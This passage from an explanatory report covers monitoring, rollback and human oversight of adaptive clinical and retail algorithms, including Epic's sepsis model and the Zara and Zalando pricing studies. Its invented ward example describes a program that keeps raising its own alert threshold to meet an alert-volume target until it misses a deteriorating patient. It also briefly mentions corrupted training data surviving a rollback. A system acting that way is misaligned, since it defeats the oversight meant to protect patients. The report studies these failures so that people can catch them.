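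In a staged release, the hospital uses the new version on a few beds or one ward before extending it. This shows how staff react and limits the damage from an obvious fault, such as a flood of alerts. It is poor at detecting smaller drops in performance, such as the one from Tuesday night's update, which lowered sensitivity from about 0.70 to 0.63 on the week's data. To detect a difference of that size reliably by comparing two groups of patients, the hospital would need about 700 deteriorations under each version. A ward with 46 a week would take fifteen weeks to record 700. Shadow mode needs far fewer patients because both versions score the same people.

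If the new version turns out badly, the hospital can roll back to an earlier one. Restoring settings 101 would bring back the threshold of 0.30, but the program would start raising it again the same night unless somebody also paused the updates. Bad training data can also undo a rollback. In the AEGIS sepsis trial, every batch was added to the training data whatever the decision, so the 25,000 corrupted records would have stayed there after the rejection and the next version would have learned from them again. A rollback should therefore restore the training data as well as the model and its settings.

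The hospital should decide in advance who may order a rollback at night, and practise doing one. It should also use the decision records to find patients affected by the version it rolled back. After Thursday, these would include everyone since Monday night who scored at least 0.30 but below the threshold in force at the time. If the hospital rents a language model, it may be unable to roll back because the supplier has withdrawn the old version. If the old version is failing too, as in assessment 10, the hospital needs a fallback that does not depend on the model.

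Old versions might help detect tampering with the training data, even if nobody plans to return to them. Afdideh and colleagues suggest running them in the background and watching for a sudden rise in disagreement with the current version. They have not tested this.

### Do safe limits remove the benefit of adapting?

Limits tight enough to prevent harm might also block the improvements that justify an adaptive system. The loss depends on how much the system would have improved. Over the first five updates in the sepsis trial, the training data doubled, but the model's ability to separate patients with sepsis from those without rose only from 0.922 to 0.924, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital would have lost very little by not updating the first model, at least while its patient population stayed the same.

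Limits on which parts of a model may change can also have little effect on how well it performs. In the lung-transplant study by Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, where each quarter brought little new data, a hospital that had allowed only recalibration would have kept the full benefit of updating.

The brain-scan trial provides better support for the objection. The fixed test set contained only scans taken after treatment, but from version 7 onwards the researchers added scans taken before surgery to the training data. The versions that AEGIS rejected did worse on post-treatment scans, but version 11 scored 0.931 on the newest batch of pre-surgery scans, compared with 0.892 for version 7 on an earlier batch. A clinic that now saw mostly patients before surgery might have been better off with a version that the rules had blocked. This is unknown because the researchers did not test versions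 7 and 11 on the same batch. The rejections are also uncertain. Scores varied so much between patients that the average over 200 of them has a standard error of about 0.02, although comparing versions on the same patients reduces the uncertainty.

The clinic could add a second fixed test set of scans taken before surgery, and have clinicians decide how much performance on one group they would give up for the other. It could also use separate models for the two groups. It should not loosen the tolerance, because that would allow losses for the original patient group without showing any gain for the new one. The reference may need to change as the patients do, but a named person should approve the change and record the reason, because gradual decline could start again if the program could move its own reference.

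On the ward, the effect of a tighter limit is easy to calculate. On Tuesday night's data, keeping the threshold at 0.32 would have produced 26 alerts a day instead of 20 and caught 32 deteriorations in the week instead of 29. That is 42 extra alerts a week for three more patients, or 14 for each. The hospital may decide that its nurses cannot manage the extra alerts, but a manager who knows both figures should make that decision, rather than a program whose only instruction is to keep alerts below 20.

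## How does an organisation notice that an adapting system has gone wrong?

The hospital uses limits and tests to decide which versions reach the ward, but a version that passed every test can still fail in use. A monitor may send wrong readings, the mix of patients may change, or the paging software may crash. The hospital needs to notice these problems in time to protect patients, rather than months later when a committee replays the records.

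### What to watch, and how soon each signal arrives

The quickest signals concern the software. The ones that matter most to patients arrive last.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults | minutes | crashes, missing readings, failed updates | a dead alert looks like a quiet ward |
| Alert volume | a day | a flood of alerts, or too few | an adaptive threshold can hold it steady |
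| Input drift | days to weeks | different patients or faulty monitors | accuracy may not have changed |
| Override rate | days to weeks | alerts that staff find useless | it covers only alerts that went out |
| Outcomes | days to months | missed patients, wrong risk estimates | treatment changes the outcomes |

To catch an alert that has stopped working, the software can send a "still running" message every few minutes to a separate program, which warns staff when the messages stop. Input drift takes longer to detect on a small ward because it takes longer to gather enough patients. AEGIS's drift detector needed batches of 500 to recognise a second hospital reliably. A rising override rate may mean that the alerts have become less accurate or only that there are too many. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* reports that clinicians often override alerts that are frequent and rarely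 relevant. Outcomes can also be very slow to appear, and a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults.

Whether an organisation notices a problem also depends on which measure of performance it watches. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its score for ranking patients held up, at 0.860 in training and 0.875 on average afterwards. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, which a check of the ranking alone would have missed.

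### A control chart for the ward

A control chart helps staff to tell ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. The hospital plots a figure every day, draws a line at its usual average, and adds limits that ordinary days rarely cross. For a count of separate events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. The ward averages 20 alerts a day, so limits three standard deviations away are

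20 ± 3 × √20 = 6.6 and 33.4

A day with 34 or more alerts, or with 6 or fewer, needs an explanation. Chance alone would produce such a day about once a year. Alerts are not fully independent, because one very ill patient can set off several, so the hospital should check the limits against its own past daily counts and widen them if necessary.

These are invented counts for the week of the missed alert:

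| Day | Threshold in force | Alerts sent | Alerts a threshold of 0.30 would have sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.30 | 31 | 31 |
| Tuesday | 0.32 | 60 | 66 |
| Wednesday | 0.35 | 22 | 32 |
| Thursday | 0.36 | 19 | 30 |

Tuesday is far outside the limits. The update records gave only seven-day averages, which hid how sudden the increase was. The hospital could have set the program to pause updates whenever a day fell outside the limits. The threshold would then have stayed at 0.32 on Tuesday night, and Thursday's patient, with a score of 0.33, would have triggered an alert. Somebody would also have looked into the 60 alerts. If most came from three patients who repeatedly set off the pager, the ward could have grouped the repeat alerts and left the threshold alone.

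On Wednesday and Thursday the number of alerts sent looks normal only because the program had raised the threshold. Alert volume is therefore a poor way to monitor a system that adjusts itself to control that volume. The hospital should also chart the threshold itself and the number of alerts that a fixed threshold would have produced. In the last column, every day's figure is well above 20, although only Tuesday's crosses the limit.

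A cumulative sum detects such smaller, lasting changes. Each day the hospital subtracts 22.5 from the number of alerts and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. If the true average rises from 20 to 25, the total grows by about 2.5 a day and passes a limit of 22 after roughly nine days. The ordinary chart would take about three weeks, because at that average only one day in twenty reaches 34 alerts.

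### What went wrong in two trials of online learning

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of faults in two systems that learned while people were using them. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries options and learns from the results, to decide twice a day whether to send a person a prompt on their phone.

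Oralytics encouraged 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics to brush their teeth well. It measured their brushing with sensors in an electric toothbrush and updated its decision rules every week. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and each participant took part for 70 days. MiWaves was designed to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 across the United States use less cannabis. It learned every day from how much they engaged with the app. It ran from March to May 2024, and each participant took part for 30 days.

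The teams listed possible faults in advance and graded them red, yellow or green. Red faults, such as sending someone far too many prompts, harm participants' experience or make the data useless for research, and staff must fix them at once. Yellow faults stop the program from learning or from choosing with its latest rules. Green faults are events that staff must document so that analysts can allow for them later. Automatic emails warned staff of faults. Oralytics staff also checked a dashboard every day, and MiWaves staff got a daily summary of the past week's decisions.

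Each trial also had fallbacks. Every morning, Oralytics stored a schedule on each participant's phone for all the remaining days of the trial, and the phone followed it if it lost contact. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the program built the schedule. For the current day, it used the participant's latest data. For the rest of the first two weeks, it assumed that brushing would stay the same and that the participant had not opened the app. After that, it set the probability of sending a prompt to 0.5. If the program could not build a schedule properly, it used 0.5 throughout. If data were missing or malformed, it stored them but did not learn from them. In MiWaves, the coordinating software sent prompts with a probability of 0.5 when the learning program did not respond.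 After a failed update, the learning program kept its previous rules.

The trials needed these fallbacks:

| Trial | Fault | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | the learning program crashed twice | no new schedules that day | phones used stored schedules |
| Oralytics | the program lost its database three times | it could not personalise its choices | prompts with a probability of 0.5 |
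| Oralytics | a data request failed once, and malformed data arrived once | unusable data for two participants | the program left the data out of its learning |
| Oralytics | the coordinating software did not wait for all the schedules | some phones received blank schedules | staff noticed, and the team fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves | nobody told the program that staff had removed fraudulent participants | a participant received the choice meant for another | a fix within one day |
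| MiWaves | participants changed time zone and missed a check-in | missing data, then wrong times of day | the program left out the data, and the team corrected the times within two business days |
| MiWaves | the cloud computer ran short of memory | crashes, one of them during a daily update | the old rules stayed in use, and the team added memory and a new check |

Almost all of these faults lay in the software around the learning program, or in the connections between the two. The checks for too many or too few prompts and for probabilities outside the permitted range never found a problem, but this is weak evidence that the learning went well. In Oralytics, the formula for the probability could only give values between 0.2 and 0.8, so that check would have caught a software error but not a bad choice within the range. Trella and colleagues also limit yellow faults to technical failures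 and exclude causes such as poor starting values or a changed population. The monitors were not designed to detect a program that ran without technical faults but learned the wrong lesson, which is what happened on the invented ward.

Some of the grades are also questionable. The team graded the mix-up between participants yellow and the blank schedules green, although both changed what people received. A hospital would do better to grade a fault by its effect on the patient, whichever component caused it. Staff discovered the blank schedules when they noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The learning program itself was working correctly at the time.

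The Oralytics team had little time before launch and used broad checks, such as a single warning for any failed communication, so its developers spent longer tracing each fault. The MiWaves team learned from this and built more specific checks, which took more work at the start but made faults quicker to fix.

A fallback cannot repair every fault. If a database fails to save data, it may be unclear what the fallback should be. And if a check counts prompts over a week, a participant may already have received too many by the time the check detects the problem.

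The ward could copy the layers of fallbacks, but not the coin toss. Random prompting suits a toothbrushing app because an unnecessary prompt does little harm and the known probability keeps the data useful for later analysis, but paging nurses about a random half of the patients would be absurd. If the ward's nightly update fails, the alert should keep the last approved settings. If the scoring stops, the software should notify the nurse in charge, and nurses should assess every patient at set times using a paper chart. The decision record should name the fallback in use so that a reviewer does not replay the wrong rule.

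### Why success can look like failure

An alert that works changes the outcomes that seem to offer the most direct check on the system. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment. The system flags 80 of these and 120 others. Nurses respond to every flag, and treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
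|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 80/200 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |

The system predicted as well as before, but its measured sensitivity is 13 points too low and its measured precision is half the true figure. More effective treatment would lower both figures further, and if it prevented every deterioration among the flagged patients, measured sensitivity would be zero.

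Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent of its true value and measured precision by about 65 per cent. The share of patients without an alert who stay well is not distorted. It is 780 out of 800 in both columns because the system did not change their care. A hospital can therefore track collapses among patients without an alert without correction, as long as staff see only the alerts and not the scores behind them.

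Retraining on the recorded outcomes builds the measurement error into the model's predictions. The flagged patients had a 40 per cent risk of deteriorating without treatment, but the recorded rate is 20 per cent. A model trained on these data will score similar patients at 0.20, below the ward's original threshold of 0.30, so they will no longer trigger alerts. Without treatment, the rate of deterioration among them returns to 40 per cent. The next retraining would restore the alerts, and the cycle could repeat.

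The ward's own update tests have the same weakness. They count a patient as a false alarm if an earlier alert saved that patient, so the drop from 33 to 31 deteriorations caught in Monday night's test may understate the harm.

Vaid and colleagues measured the damage from retraining in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicts death lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity when they held sensitivity at 90 per cent. The model would then raise more false alarms for patients who would have survived anyway.

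One system can also spoil the data for another. The death model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity when the researchers built it after a model for kidney injury was already in use. When both ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every setting.

Designers of real systems face the same problem. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions, and family doctors could already see the third version's scores when researchers built the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the possibility that doctors' responses to those scores had changed the outcomes the fourth version was trained on.

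Good performance figures can also be misleading. Suppose a model predicts that some patients have a poor chance of surviving an operation, so surgeons stop offering it to them. If those patients then die, the model looks accurate, even if the operation would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model's performance can stay stable while it does harm, and that a decline after launch may be a sign of benefit. A hospital should therefore not treat a fall in measured accuracy as sufficient reason to retrain or switch off a system.

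### Measuring accuracy when staff act on the alerts

The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and see what happens to them. In the example above, the hospital might withhold them from 100 of the 1,000 patients. Ten of these would deteriorate, and the system would flag eight of the ten without alerting staff, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80 per cent. But alerts would have prevented four of those eight deteriorations. With only ten cases, the estimate would also be very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 49 to 94 per cent. To narrow the interval to about eight points either side, the hospital would have to withhold alerts from 1,000 patients and accept about 40 preventable deteriorations.

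Withholding alerts is hard to defend once staff rely on the system. Ansari and colleagues argue that an alert can become the standard of care, so that patients without it face extra risk or get less attention. Withholding is easier to justify before launch, when nobody depends on the alert, or for a new version running in shadow mode. A hospital could also randomise alerts only for patients with borderline scores, where the benefit is in doubt, but the results would then apply only to those patients.

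An organisation could also judge the system by patients' overall results, such as the number of collapses on the ward. These results matter more than accuracy, but they depend on many things besides the system. They may improve because winter has ended, or stay the same because nurses ignore good alerts or have no effective treatment to offer.

Analysts could also add treatment to the model as an extra input, but this often backfires. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so an ordinary predictive model learns to associate treatment with high risk and raises the scores of the patients whose recorded outcomes have improved. Leaving treated patients out of the data would be no better, because it would remove most of the high-risk cases.

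Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the system prevented and adding them back. In the example, 20 per cent of patients received treatment because of an alert, and treatment lowered their average risk by 0.20. The system therefore prevented deterioration in 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of all patients. The corrected figures are

precision = 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.40

sensitivity = 1 − 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80

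Here 0.02 is the share of all patients who deteriorated without an alert, and 0.06 is the share who deteriorated in total. Both results match the true values. If some patients had received the treatment before the system arrived, the calculation would subtract the benefit they got from it.

The method depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed the treatment lowered the risk by only 0.10, the corrected precision would be 0.30 and the sensitivity 0.75. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, the hospital needs data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing. So far the method has worked in simulations, for systems that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient. The ward alert scores each patient every fifteen minutes, so the method would need to be extended before the hospital could use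 it there.

A cumulative sum does not avoid the problem by itself. Ansari and colleagues note that an earlier cumulative-sum method, which monitored changes in calibration, became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more.

All these methods require the hospital to know who received an alert and what staff did next. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. The ward's decision records would already do this.

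### The Epic sepsis alert

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical-record software, released an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version gave fixed weights to its inputs, so it did not adapt, but its history shows how much a hospital can miss without its own monitoring.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent, yet alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not test the alerts' accuracy, and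 the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified.

A control chart could have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 per cent, which puts the chart's upper limit at 10.3 per cent. The share reached 10.6 per cent in the second week after the first case. Because the hospitals were emptying, the total number of alerts did not pass its own limit of 1,047 until the fourth week, about when Michigan paused the system. These figures pool 24 hospitals, and the limits for a single hospital would be wider. An adaptive threshold like the ward's might have removed the warning altogether by rising just as patients became sicker.

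Epic's sepsis model had accuracy problems before the pandemic. Researchers at Michigan Medicine checked nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model scored 63 per cent on the usual measure of how well a model separates patients, where 50 per cent is chance. Epic had stated 76 to 83 per cent. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that later research at the same university found the model did no better than chance on predictions made before patients had received treatment or medical tests. Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from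 treatments and tests ordered by doctors who already suspected sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can train on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering more than 900,000 patients and gave the sepsis model a score of 0.65. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the reviewed studies mostly tested its first-generation models.

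The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so one hospital's setting could be badly wrong for another.

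The alerts were live during that study, which may have made the model look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. They think a large effect is unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

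Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this difficulty by running the second version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system. They trained it on local data, left it unchanged from March to August 2024, checked its performance every week and found no drift. The same model scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same patients, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed its definition between two checks could easily mistake the difference for a change in the model. With the definition used in training, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common first step when doctors suspect sepsis.

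Local training also brings back the problem of altered outcomes. The four health systems in the larger study had sent alerts from the first version before they trained the second on past patients. If those alerts prevented some cases of sepsis, the second version may have learned to underestimate the risk of sepsis in similar patients. The effect was probably small, because the first version missed so many cases, but a third version would be more prone to this error if it were trained on patients whom the better second version had helped.

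## Can the people who use the system oversee it?

Control charts show how an alert performs over many patients. To catch a mistake about a single patient, most organisations rely on the person who receives the advice. Lawmakers do too. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether people can do this depends on what the organisation asks of them.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe three arrangements. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision and can correct the system's output. A human "on the loop" lets the system run, watches how it performs and steps in when something looks wrong. A human "in command" has the final say over the system and its objectives. On the invented ward, they might look like this:

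| | Approving each recommendation | Supervising a stream of them | Setting goals and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual name | in the loop | on the loop | in command |
| Example | a nurse checks the patient after every page | an analyst watches charts of alerts and missed patients | managers set the daily limit on alerts and the range for the threshold |
| Time | grows with every recommendation | a regular slot, almost regardless of volume | a few long meetings a year |
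| Knowledge | the patient, and the mistakes the system tends to make | what normal performance looks like | how many missed patients each limit costs |
| Authority | to depart from the advice | to pause updates or switch to the fallback | to change or withdraw the system |

Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones, but they don't account for the workload. Suppose one nurse reviews the alerts from several wards and gets 200 in an eight-hour shift. At 90 seconds each, the reviews take five hours, which leaves her three hours for everything else.

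She would still not have looked at Thursday's patient, because the system sent no alert. To catch such cases, somebody would have to review every score. The ward alone produces 960 scores in eight hours. At 90 seconds each, reviewing them would take three nurses the full eight hours, and they could use that time to assess the patients directly.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can get round these restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it.

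Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. In most of the studies he reviews, people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides usually make decisions worse. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the advice did not fix these problems, and in some studies they increased trust in wrong advice.

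Green thinks this kind of oversight is inherently difficult. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that if people can't catch the errors, an oversight rule makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and shifts attention (and often blame) from those who chose the system to those who operate it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only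 by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit the justification for public review and approval. Human oversight would remain, but the main safeguard would move from the person handling the case to the people who decide whether and how to use the system.

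Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily, and try to work out what it needs to succeed. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It has three layers: oversight of single outputs in real time; "systemic" oversight, in which people study many outputs and change the system; and checks on whether the system complies with rules and contracts. In each layer, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

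On Thursday night, the ward did not meet the first of these conditions. The nurse had no sign that anything was wrong, so better training or more authority would not have helped her catch the error. An analyst watching the control chart could have caught it.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI. The hiring example showed that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other, which is useful to know before launch. The exercise tested whether the template prompts good questions, but not whether organisations that use it have fewer failures. The researchers define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, so an organisation that adopts their template would still need the sort of evidence Green asks for.

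### How often do people catch wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's advice too much and to discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A nurse who took the pager's silence on Thursday as a sign that the patient was stable would have made an error of omission.

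The clearest numbers come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
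|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, and all three groups gave wrong answers in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. The suggestions were right in 70 per cent of the 40 later cases. If the rates in the table held for those cases, the very experienced readers would have been right about 71 per cent of the time, almost no better than the suggestions alone, and the inexperienced readers about 62 per cent of the time, which is worse. Real systems may err less often than this fake one, and radiologists in a clinic have more information and more at stake, so these figures are not estimates for practice.

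Other studies support this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice increased their chance (presumably the odds) of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. The paper adds that people defer more when the advice is harder to check. *The unintended negative consequences* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a language model followed it even when it was wrong.

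Expertise in the task seems to protect people better than warnings do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists read written cases with a model's estimate of breast cancer risk. The more advanced trainees had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias that the others had. That ratio is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but its direction fits the mammogram results. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

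People can also fail to make use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, now an old model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. It also cites signs of larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI. An organisation therefore can't assume that a good doctor using a good model will do better than either alone.

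### When there are too many alerts

People who receive too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, gradually stop responding to them. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, report that clinicians consistently override more than 90 per cent of drug-interaction warnings. One study they review, from British primary care, found that override rates rose with the number of alerts. Another found that users who faced many alerts shifted from analysing each one to applying quick rules of thumb.

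Clinicians may be right to override 90 per cent of warnings if nine in ten are irrelevant, so a rate that high does not show carelessness. The danger is that they also dismiss the relevant warnings from habit. Better targeting helps somewhat. When hospitals tailored warnings about kidney patients' drugs to the clinical context, clinicians inappropriately overrode fewer of them. The position of an alert on the screen also affected override rates, which suggests that clinicians were not judging each alert on its merits. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals in rich countries, and the review covers research only up to March 2024.

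Alert fatigue was a sound reason for the ward's managers to limit alerts to 20 a day. Catching one more patient would have taken 14 extra alerts, which would have made nurses less attentive to other alerts. A system that learns from overrides adds another risk. Suppose the ward's program treated every dismissed page as a false alarm. On a busy night, nurses would dismiss pages because they had no time to look, and the program would learn to classify such patients as not needing a nurse. The decision record should therefore distinguish "checked the patient, no action needed" from "did not check", and the program should learn only from the first.

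### What happened when managers overruled the system

Retailers can measure in money whether overrides help, and they can randomise overrides without endangering anyone. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15 per cent of the stores and the merchants in the rest.

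The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. Merchants did worse than the software on products whose sales had levelled off or were falling, but better on newer products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because new products have little sales history for the software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part.

The two fashion companies that other researchers studied are closer to the ward because their systems recalculated prices every week from new sales data. At Zara, software recommended markdowns for the clearance sales, and a manager in each country decided whether to follow them. The company expected managers to do so, because a 2008 pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent and their pay depended on revenue. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that managers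 often did not follow the recommendations in the winter sale of 2010. Managers of countries with company-owned stores accepted 61.0 per cent of the recommended prices, and those of franchise countries accepted 46.4 per cent.

The managers seem to have kept to their old rule of thumb of cutting the price if the stock would not sell out in time. They often reduced a price that the software had advised leaving alone. Each extra week that stock was expected to last raised the probability of an override by about one percentage point. When they had more prices to set, managers of company-owned stores overrode the software more often, while franchise managers did so slightly less.

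Zara then added a revenue measure to the screen, which had no significant effect. A year later, the company put the manager's own figure from the previous year next to it, and acceptance among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 points compared with the other group. It rose by 15 points among those who had followed the software least and fell by about 5 among those who had followed it most. The company changed every country's screen at once, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The study also measured how often managers agreed with the software, not whether each override lost money. On a ward, a manager who aimed only for higher acceptance could easily increase automation bias.

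Zalando, an online retailer, went further and secretly blocked overrides. Its algorithm sets a price for each product in each country, and category managers can lower it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments, each lasting about two weeks. Before the first, Zalando ranked the managers' price cuts by its own forecasts of profit margin, and it tested blocking only on the lower half. The second covered the whole range of products.

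| Effect of blocking the managers' price cuts | First experiment: worse half only | Second experiment: all price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

The profit figure in the first experiment is probably so large because these products earned so little to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers again divided the price cuts by forecast quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, but that result was not statistically significant.

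The managers knew about new fashion trends that the algorithm could not detect. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust to each market. Huelden and colleagues think some of the good overrides were cases where a manager was right to exceed the algorithm's limits, such as its maximum weekly price change. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. Two weeks is also too short to show what became of the unsold stock.

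Zalando also had a second layer of human approval, which illustrates Green's worry about rubber stamps. Pricing managers approved the category managers' price cuts in batches that could contain thousands of products, and checked only whether the overall discount level suited the country. That is a reasonable way to supervise a budget, but it does not amount to reviewing each price.

Green's claim that people usually override algorithms for the worse fits the average result at the car-parts retailer, but not Zalando's second experiment. In both companies, overrides helped when staff had information that the software lacked. Zalando could also predict which overrides were likely to be bad. A hospital could try the same with its own records, though it would need far more cases than one ward supplies. It should use the predictions to ask for a second opinion rather than to block a nurse's override.

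### When an update makes experience misleading

People who work with a system for a while learn where it goes wrong. A nurse may know that an alert is reliable for older patients but often goes off needlessly for young athletes with slow pulses. This is some of the most useful knowledge an overseer can have, but an update to the system can suddenly make it false.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect in an online game. Paid participants decided whether objects on a production line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares, that players could discover only by experience. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer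 computed for certain, which earned nothing.

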